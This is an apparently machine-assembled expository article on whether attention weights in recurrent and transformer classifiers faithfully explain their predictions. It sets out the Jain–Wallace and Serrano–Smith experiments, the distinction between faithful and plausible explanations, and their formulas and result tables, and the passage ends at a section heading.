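# Attention weights as explanations: the GlobEnc method and the debate over whether attention reflects model reasoning

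## Attention, transformer layers and what an explanation should do

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines information from different parts of an input in varying proportions. At each step, the network computes non-negative attention weights that sum to 1 and determine how strongly that step draws on each position in the input. In a text model, the positions correspond to tokens (words or pieces of words), so one can colour each word by its weight. The resulting heatmap looks like an explanation of the model's decision, with the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for it.

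Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether an attention heatmap is an explanation, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still treats the difference between attention as a mechanism and as an explanation as an open research question. Some have tried to improve the heatmap instead of abandoning it. For example, *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added most of the surrounding network to the analysis. Both the criticism and the attempts at improvement depend on what attention weights do inside a model and what people expect from an explanation.

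### Attention as a weighted sum

Attention in its present form comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept one vector for every source word. Each time their network produces a word of the translation, it computes new weights and uses them to take a weighted average of the source vectors.

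Text classifiers use the same device in a simpler form. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a recurrent network that passes over the text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each token $t$. A small scoring function then assigns each hidden state a number $u_t$, and a softmax turns the scores of all $T$ tokens into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(u_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

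The output layer receives only the weighted sum, $h_\alpha$. It multiplies this vector by learned parameters $\theta$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, for instance that a film review is positive. The hidden states serve as value vectors here because the attention weights multiply them.

With a single output, the quantity inside $\sigma$ splits into one term per position, $\alpha_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$, which depends on the hidden state as well as the attention weight. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.8 and $\theta \cdot h_t = 1$, while another has a weight of 0.2 and $\theta \cdot h_t = 10$. The terms are 0.8 and 2, so the position with the smaller weight moves the output more.

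Attention weights are also hard to interpret because a hidden state represents more than the word at its position. Bahdanau and colleagues already noted that each of their source vectors contains information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on nearby words. A large weight at the position of "film" may therefore bring in much of the information the network has taken from the adjective before it.

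### One layer of a transformer encoder

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and built a model, the transformer, in which attention alone carries information from one position to another. In self-attention every position draws on the positions of the same text. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines the attention weight, and the weight multiplies the value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

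$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Row $i$ of the softmax holds the weights of position $i$. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with the length of the vectors, since very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from.

The transformer at the centre of the work on GlobEnc is BERT, an encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained to fill in masked words and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and represents every token by 768 numbers. One layer transforms the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ in this order:

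1. **Heads.** Each head $h$ computes its own attention weights and its own value vectors, and forms the sum $z_i^h = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h\, v^h(x_j)$. In BERT-base a head works with vectors of 64 numbers.
2. **Output projection.** The layer joins the results of the heads end to end and multiplies them by a learned matrix $W_O$, which blends the heads into one vector $z_i$ of full length.
3. **First residual connection.** The layer adds the token's own input to this result: $z_i^+ = z_i + x_i$. The old representation thus goes forward whatever the attention weights are.
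4. **First layer normalization.** The layer centres $z_i^+$, divides it by its standard deviation, rescales each dimension with learned weights and adds a learned offset. Call the result $\tilde{z}_i$.
5. **Feed-forward network.** Two linear transformations with a non-linear function between them process each position separately. In BERT-base the vector expands to 3,072 numbers in the middle and shrinks back to 768.
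6. **Second residual connection.** The layer adds the feed-forward network's input to its output: $\tilde{z}_i^+ = \text{FFN}(\tilde{z}_i) + \tilde{z}_i$.
7. **Second layer normalization.** The same kind of normalization, with its own learned weights, gives $\tilde{x}_i$, which the next layer takes as its input.

Attention weights are worth examining because only the attention heads move information between positions. But the weights appear only in the first of the seven steps. The value transformation and the output projection can shrink or enlarge each weighted contribution, the residual connection adds a contribution from the token itself that the weights don't include, and the normalizations and the feed-forward network alter the mixture afterwards.

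Attention weights are even harder to interpret in a model with many layers. For a 20-token sentence, the recurrent classifier produces 20 attention weights, while BERT-base produces 57,600 (12 layers × 12 heads × 20 × 20 token pairs), so anyone drawing a heatmap has to select some weights or average them. After the first layer, the weights also apply to vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens.

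In a BERT classifier, the natural place to look is the [CLS] token, which Devlin and colleagues put in front of every input. The classification layer receives only the final vector of this token, so information about a word can influence the decision only if some layer has carried it to [CLS]. Modarressi and colleagues therefore take the [CLS] row of their combined attribution matrix as the contribution of each input token to the decision. The vector acquires this role through training on the task; Devlin and colleagues note that before fine-tuning it is not a meaningful representation of the sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and intermediate layers encode useful context that is missing from the [CLS] vector. An explanation of the decision has to trace the information that reached [CLS], which may be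 less than the model had extracted from the text.

### How heatmaps came to serve as explanations

Researchers have read attention weights as importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a source vector for the next word, and they printed grids of the weights between English sentences and their French translations. For "European Economic Area", the strong weights were on "Area" when the network produced "zone", then moved back one word at a time, as French word order requires. A reader who knows both languages can check this pattern against the words that correspond, but a sentiment classifier has no comparable alignment to check.

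Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible side benefit of self-attention, and pointed to heads whose behaviour seemed related to sentence structure. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) later introduced open-source software that shows every layer and head of a model in one view. Other researchers found heads that link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they refer to. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the appeal of attention weights to their explicit map from token to token, which resembles the way people read, whereas the internal states of a recurrent network are opaque. They add that researchers rarely stated the assumption that strongly attended tokens matter for the model's decision.

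Jain and Wallace stated this assumption in order to test it, and they included themselves among those who had relied on it, since one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. Their opening example is a heatmap over a hostile film review, which a classifier scores at 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. The attention weight falls on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". Most readers would accept this as the explanation for the score, because a person would have based the same judgement on that word.

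### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two desirable qualities of an explanation, using terms that are now standard in the field. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second model that learns from human-written explanations to justify each output of the first. Its justifications may read well, but nothing ties them to the first model's computation. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a classifier that relied on punctuation would highlight commas, which readers would find absurd. The distinction matters when people act on the explanation. For example, a judge may see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the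 accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because it gives the judge no reason for suspicion.

People therefore cannot test faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters do not know how the model reached its answer, and would not need the explanation if they did. Showing that people work better with the explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlighting would have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

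Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse, even for people who set out to separate them. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) describes a faithful measure of importance as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision. It then formalizes this with an oracle that divides the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant ones according to a human reader's judgement. By Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria, this defines plausibility instead. If a classifier had learned to rely on directors' names, an explanation that accurately showed this would fail the test, because a human reader would judge the names irrelevant.

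Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be some input on which it fails to match the model. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs, and left it to others to build such a measure. That is a fair standard for attention too, though whether a heatmap is faithful enough then depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

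### Three claims behind one heatmap

The modest claim, that an attention weight describes one step of the computation, is true by construction. In the film review, the hidden state at "waste" made up the largest share of the weighted sum. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, call this partial transparency, meaning that part of the model corresponds to something people can understand, here a weighting of hidden states. No experiment on predictions could refute this claim, but it explains little about the model's decision.

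Most people who look at a heatmap read the weights as a ranking of the input words by their importance to the prediction. On this reading, "waste" mattered more than any other word in the review. That is an empirical claim, and it could be false for several reasons that follow from the mechanics above. The hidden state at "waste" may carry information from its neighbours, so the weight belongs, as Tutek and Šnajder put it, to the word in context. A position with a small weight may hold a vector with a large effect. In a transformer, information may also travel through the residual connections. Ranking the words at all also assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, so that each can have its own score.

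The strongest claim about attention weights is that they give the reason for a decision, for example that the model called a review negative because the reviewer called the film a waste of time. Ranking the words correctly by importance would not establish this. A method could correctly rank both words in "not bad" at the top without showing that "not" reverses "bad", because a list of scores doesn't represent relations between words. Wiegreffe and Pinter ask whether high weights on certain words lead the model to its prediction, and in 2019 they judged the question largely unanswered. The dispute that year began when Jain and Wallace moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the model's output stayed at 0.01.

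### A case where the claims come apart

In the same year, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same model. The study examined sentiment between a named source and a named target. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator", and "respect" conveys the sentiment. Human annotators had marked such words in the data as rationales. The study compared two versions of a recurrent classifier. The first learned its attention weights through ordinary training, while the second was also penalized during training when its weights departed from the human rationales. The paper calls the second version's attention "trained" and the first's "untrained", although the first version learned its weights too.

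For MPQA, a corpus of news text, crowd workers compared heatmaps of trained and untrained attention for sentences that both models had classified correctly with confidence above 0.5. In about 700 evaluations, the workers found trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and untrained attention 87.9%. They judged the trained version better in 34.7% of cases and the untrained version better in 18.0%, with the rest tied. Supervision also raised the model's accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% when it had to decide only the kind of sentiment.

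The researchers then checked whether the trained attention weights were highest for the word the model relied on most. They masked each word in turn and treated the one whose absence lowered the model's confidence most as the most influential. They then went down the words in order of attention weight until they reached it, which took 16.98 words on average. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total attention weight, compared with an expected 0.5 for a random ordering. By this measure, the heatmaps that people preferred were somewhat worse than chance at finding the most influential word.

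This is good evidence that human approval does not show that attention ranks words correctly by influence, let alone that it gives the model's reason. It is weaker evidence against attention in general, because the measure considers only the single most influential word, and masking one word at a time is an imperfect way to identify it. The same training did work on a second corpus, where annotators had marked rationales of fewer than two words on average. For correctly classified sentences, the search for the most influential word fell from 8.46 words to 2.02, and the attention weight on words ranked above it fell from 0.78 to 0.10. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer MPQA rationales, such as "dissatisfaction over", taught the model to put weight on words it did not need. Whether attention is faithful may therefore depend on the data and the training, as Jacovi and Goldberg's graded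 standard would suggest.

### Yardsticks without a ground truth

Nobody has a list of the words a neural network used, so every test of a heatmap compares it with some other measurement. Zhong and colleagues used a form of leave-one-out, which removes or masks one token and records the change in output. This measurement has a clear meaning but can miss redundancy. If a review contains "awful" twice, removing either one may change the output very little.

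Gradients can be used to score tokens without removing anything. Each token enters the network as a vector, called its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to that embedding measures how quickly the output would change if the embedding changed very slightly. Modarressi and colleagues multiply this gradient by the embedding, dimension by dimension, and use the length of the resulting vector as the token's saliency score.

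A deletion test evaluates an explanation's whole ranking of tokens. The experimenter removes tokens in ranked order and records how the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, removing the top tokens should change the prediction most. A companion test keeps only the top tokens and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

Jain and Wallace assessed attention by comparing it with gradients and leave-one-out. They conceded that neither measure is enough to interpret a model, but defended both because their meaning is at least known. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two requirements that these measures can fail. An explanation must predict how an intervention would affect the model, and the intervention must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. Gradients can fail the first requirement because they describe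 minute changes, while people usually want to know what would happen without the word. Removing tokens can fail the second because a text with gaps may be unlike anything the model has processed before. When attention weights disagree with one of these measures, either the weights or the measure may be at fault.

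## Tests on trained recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a classifier's predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither requirement held consistently in recurrent classifiers. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) required only that removing the most heavily weighted inputs to the attention layer change the decision sooner than removing others. Their results were mixed. Both pairs of researchers tested trained models, changing the attention weights or the input but not the learned parameters.

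### Jain and Wallace's models and data

Most of Jain and Wallace's results come from models that use a bidirectional LSTM as the encoder, the part that turns words into hidden states. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network in which each hidden state can depend on every word. For contrast, they also trained models with an averaging encoder, which transforms each word separately, so each hidden state depends on only one word. A third, convolutional encoder combines each word with a few neighbours.

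"Attention is not Explanation" used twelve datasets. Seven involve choosing between two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, posts about hockey and baseball, or hospital discharge summaries with and without a code for diabetes. Four consist of questions about a passage. The last, SNLI, contains sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the question and sentence-pair tasks, the attention weights also depend on a vector representing the question or the second sentence. The main results are for the scoring function that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, but the transformer's scaled dot product gave broadly similar results.

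### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace gave every word a leave-one-out score and a gradient score. The gradient score is the absolute value of the dot product between the word's embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient, so the score measures how a small change to a word would affect the output if the word kept the weight shown in the heatmap.

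They then compared the order of the words by attention weight with their order by each score, using a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau$. For a text of $T$ words without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both measures put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows the mean for each dataset, with one figure per class where Jain and Wallace report the classes separately.

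| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Tweets on adverse drug reactions | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
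| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1 (questions on one fact) | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
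| bAbI 2 (two facts) | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI 3 (three facts) | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

With the recurrent encoder, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on SST was about 0.39, so the two ranked roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups it was about 0.1, or 55% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the averaging encoder, the correlations were about 0.69 and 0.65, or more than 80% of pairs. Correlations also varied widely between texts. On SST, the standard deviation was about 0.2, and the correlation was not statistically significant in about 40% of sentences.

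These figures would refute the claim that attention in recurrent encoders ranks words by importance if gradients or leave-one-out gave the true ranking. But neither is ground truth, and Jain and Wallace concede that nobody can say objectively how strong the correlation should be. They base their case on the finding that gradients and leave-one-out correlated with each other considerably better than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI was the only exception.

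A weakness of Kendall's $\tau$ is that it counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. If only ten words in a 115-word newsgroup post affect the decision, 5,460 of the post's 6,555 pairs contain none of those ten. Even if attention ranked the ten words perfectly and the rest at random, $\tau$ would be only about 0.17. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may depress their figures. They reply that this noise should also have depressed the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and the correlations for the averaging encoder, and that neither was low. Noise is therefore not the whole cause, but as they also acknowledge, attention may still agree well with the other measures about the few most important words.

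Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, consider Kendall's $\tau$ misleading because the order of words with very small scores can affect it heavily. They used Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the sizes of the scores. Their recurrent model, a one-directional LSTM, gave a mean correlation between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. Pearson's correlation has the opposite bias, since one or two words with very large scores can dominate it, but Jain and Wallace's low figure for 20 Newsgroups probably reflects disagreement over words that hardly matter. On other tasks the agreement was poor by both measures, with Pearson correlations of 0.16 on bAbI 2 and 0.19 on a task of recognizing paraphrased questions. The choice of correlation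 also matters for GlobEnc, because Modarressi and colleagues later used agreement with gradients to evaluate it.

### Mixing in the encoder

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes most of the disagreement, because its hidden states mix information from the whole text and a heatmap does not show which word the information came from.

The gradient score does follow the information back to its source. With the weights held fixed, and $x_t$ standing for the embedding of word $t$, the score for a model with a single output is

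$$g_t = |\sigma'| \cdot \left| \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} x_t \right|$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function and is the same for every word. The sum runs over all positions $s$ because a change to one word can alter every hidden state. Word $t$ can therefore have a high score while its own weight, $\alpha_t$, is close to zero. In the averaging encoder, word $t$ affects only $h_t$, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

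$$g_t = |\sigma'| \cdot \alpha_t \left| \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} x_t \right|$$

The attention weight is now a factor of the gradient score, so part of the agreement between the two measures follows from the structure of the model. They can still disagree because the other factor differs from word to word. The correlations are higher in the averaging column, as expected if mixing is the problem.

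The same gap appeared in much longer documents. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) trained models to predict outcomes such as death within a year or readmission to hospital from notes of about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. The mean correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49 for the recurrent encoder and between 0.55 and 0.89 for an encoder that transforms each word separately.

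### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace's other requirement was that different weights should produce a different prediction. To test it, they took each text, shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times and recomputed the output each time from the same hidden states. They measured the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the classes:

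$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |\hat{y}_{1c} - \hat{y}_{2c}|$$

With two classes, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. If the probability that a review is positive rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the distance is 0.05.

For the hostile film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste", shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Predictions for many texts in the other datasets also changed little, even when a single word had held a large share of the weight. A reader looking at the heatmaps for these texts would have credited the prediction to that word.

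Mixing can explain this result as well. When new weights $\alpha'_t$ replace the old ones, the quantity inside $\sigma$ changes by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the differences between them sum to 0. If $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the same at every position, the expression is 0 and the weights have no effect on the output. The model gets closer to this condition when the encoder spreads the decisive information over all the hidden states.

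Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states for each text are by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and their mean. This average is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. The averages for their datasets ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while vectors with random directions would have given 0.02 to 0.30. They then trained a second set of models with a penalty on this similarity, which lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.24 and usually reduced accuracy slightly. Shuffling the attention weights of these models changed their outputs substantially. This is stronger evidence for the mixing explanation than the comparison between encoders, because the penalty targeted the similarity directly and the models were still recurrent.

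### A search for adversarial weights

Shuffling produces arbitrary weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, and called them adversarial. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two, $m = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

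$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_{1t} \ln\frac{\alpha_{1t}}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_{2t} \ln\frac{\alpha_{2t}}{m_t}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when the two sets have no word in common. For a text of two words with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, swapping the weights gives a divergence of about 0.19. For each text, the search then had to solve

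$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ are the original weights and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in output that still counts as the same prediction. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification. They allowed 0.05 for question answering, where small changes spread over many possible answers can add up to a larger distance. In practice they looked for several sets of adversarial weights at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences among them, and recorded the largest divergence from the original.

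The divergence was often close to 0.69, which means the search had moved almost all the weight to other words. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had originally held most of the weight. In every dataset, the search still found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for some texts with one dominant word.

The shuffling and the search test whether attention gives the reason for a decision. The film review gets a score of 0.01 whether the weight is on "waste" or on "was", so we cannot conclude that the classifier gave that score because the weight was on "waste". The word "waste" may still have been decisive, because the hidden state at "was" can contain information from it. In that case, both sets of weights pass the same evidence to the output layer and only the heatmaps differ.

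Jain and Wallace concede that their attention function might never produce the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this a central objection, since the search computes new weights separately for each text. Jain and Wallace also accept that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction. For example, a film reviewer may complain about a waste of time and also describe wanting to leave the cinema. A heatmap that highlighted only one of these remarks would be incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace maintain that a good explanation should show all such reasons, but concede that one may be enough for some users.

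The threshold also makes adversarial weights easier to find when the classifier is confident. For an output to rise from 0.01 to 0.02, which still counts as unchanged, the quantity inside $\sigma$ has to rise by about 0.70. Starting from an output of 0.50, a rise of only 0.04 in that quantity would reach the same limit. The output function therefore explains part of the classifier's apparent insensitivity to attention weights. In a long text, some different sets of weights also give exactly the same weighted sum.

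### The Diabetes exception and a substitute for learned weights

The results were different for the discharge summaries labelled for diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only weights that resembled the original ones. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output, as in most other datasets. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are almost certain signs of the disease, and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight. In a summary without such words, moving the weight makes little difference.

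Mohankumar and colleagues found that hidden states on the Diabetes data were about as similar as on other datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61. This doesn't contradict the mixing explanation, because the output depends on $\theta \cdot h_t$, and vectors that point in roughly the same direction can still differ in their component along $\theta$. But overall similarity therefore cannot predict whether a heatmap is trustworthy. The Diabetes result suggests that heatmaps are more informative when the evidence for a class is concentrated in a few words, and that they may be informative for one class but not the other.

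Jain and colleagues tried a different substitution on their clinical notes. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed coefficient, and converted the coefficients' sizes into attention weights. They then tested a trained recurrent model with these weights in place of its learned ones. The performance figures below are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

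| Task | No attention | Learned weights | Weights from logistic regression at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Complications after knee surgery | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Complications after hip surgery | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Identifying 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention helped these models, but weights from an unrelated logistic regression model preserved most of the benefit in four of the five tasks. These substitutes often differed considerably from the learned weights, though they were not arbitrary, because logistic regression also identifies words that predict the outcome. More than one sensible weighting can therefore support similar performance, which is a problem for anyone who presents the learned weights as the only explanation.

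### Erasing hidden states

Jain and Wallace's correlations could be low because attention ranks the hidden states wrongly or because the hidden states no longer correspond to single words. Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly. They considered this the lowest standard that attention might have to meet, since this test ignores everything that happens in the encoder.

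Half of Serrano and Smith's models have a single attention layer over all the words of a document. The others are hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines words into sentence vectors and a second that combines the sentence vectors into a document representation. They built both types with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder and no encoder, and trained each of the six designs on four datasets. The models either classified Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon or Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible ratings.

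To erase a set $R$ of items from the final attention layer, they set the weights of those items to zero and divided the remaining weights by their sum:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i} \quad \text{for } j \notin R$$

Renormalizing the attention weights makes them sum to 1 again. Without this step, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and the output layer would receive vectors unlike any it had processed in training. Serrano and Smith then checked for a decision flip, their term for a change in the most probable class.

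They first erased either the item with the highest weight or another chosen at random. The results below are for the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, in which the items are sentences.

| Dataset | Only the highest-weighted item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
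| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

Cases where only erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision were roughly three to nine times as common as cases where only erasing the random sentence did. Attention weights therefore contain some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of cases neither erasure changed the decision, so those cases did not show whether the highest-weighted sentence mattered more than a random one. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. They still found the result surprising, because these models typically weighted ten sentences or fewer.

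A decision flip is a coarse measure, so they also compared how far each erasure shifted the class probabilities. Erasing the highest-weighted item had the larger effect in the vast majority of cases, and most exceptions involved two items with similar weights. However, even when the highest weight exceeded the randomly chosen item's by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect.

### Ranking by weight and ranking by gradient

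Erasing several items should be more informative than erasing one if redundancy explains why a single erasure changes so little. Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed. They compared the number of removals this took with the number needed under three other orders: random, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

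This gradient differs from the one that Jain and Wallace used, which concerned the word embeddings. The output layer here is linear with a softmax, so for a predicted class $m$ the gradient works out as

$$\frac{\partial p_m}{\partial \alpha_t} = p_m\left(\theta_m \cdot h_t - \sum_c p_c\, \theta_c \cdot h_t\right)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $\theta_c$ holds the parameters for that class. The expression is large when the hidden state $h_t$ favours the predicted class over the alternatives. Multiplying it by $\alpha_t$ combines the size of the weight with the effect of the vector it multiplies, much like the term $\alpha_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$ in a classifier with one output.

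Removing items in order of attention weight usually flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but often much later than using either order based on gradients. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was faster on. In ten of those models, the gradient ranking was faster on more than half of all texts. If a smaller set of items changes the decision, the attention ranking missed that set. Serrano and Smith do not claim that gradients give the best possible ranking.

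This is better evidence against the ranking claim than a low correlation, because it tests both rankings against the same intervention instead of treating gradients as the standard. However, the comparison favours gradients in one respect. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. If a mostly positive review contains one negative sentence, the model may need to give that sentence a large weight, but removing it would only strengthen the positive prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a broader definition of importance would count influence towards any class.

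Attention also did relatively well at the top of the ranking. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item with the highest attention weight flipped the decision more often than erasing the item with the highest gradient. The product of the two did better than attention alone in all 24. Gradients outperformed attention mainly on texts that required several removals.

Many texts had to lose a great many items before the decision changed, and in some models the median document lost all or nearly all of them. Serrano and Smith found this most surprising in the recurrent models with a single attention layer, which spread their weights over hundreds of words. A heatmap of such a document typically highlights a few words, but removing all of them doesn't change the decision. Even a correct ranking would be of limited use as an explanation if readers had to consider hundreds of words together.

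### The effect of the encoder on erasure

Decisions flipped much sooner in the single-layer models with a convolutional encoder, where a word's hidden state depends only on the two words to either side. Without any encoder, a still smaller fraction of items had to be removed to flip the decision, and attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent encoder spreads information from a few words over many hidden states, as Jain and Wallace had suspected.

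In models without an encoder, ranking by attention no longer took more removals to flip a decision than ranking by gradients. This finding is more relevant to whether attention is faithful than the speed of the flips, since decisions in most of these models were easier to change and flipped sooner even under random removal. These models were also 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding recurrent ones, which is a modest loss if the heatmap matters to the user.

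Researchers still use the erasure test. *CVTA* (2026) applies it to a model that forecasts measurements such as heart rate and creatinine for patients in intensive care. The model has one attention layer over the recent values of each variable and no recurrent encoder. Erasing the three variables with the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, which is several times the intact model's error for most of the variables listed. Erasing the three with the lowest weights changed it by about 0.00001. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful.

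The test does not support a conclusion that strong. Serrano and Smith also found that high weights matter more than low ones, and attention failed only when they compared it with a better ranking. *CVTA* does not make that comparison. The most heavily weighted variable may also be the obvious one. In an example forecast of creatinine, 84% of the weight was on the patient's latest creatinine value, which any reasonable method would have ranked near the top.

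### Which models and tasks the results cover

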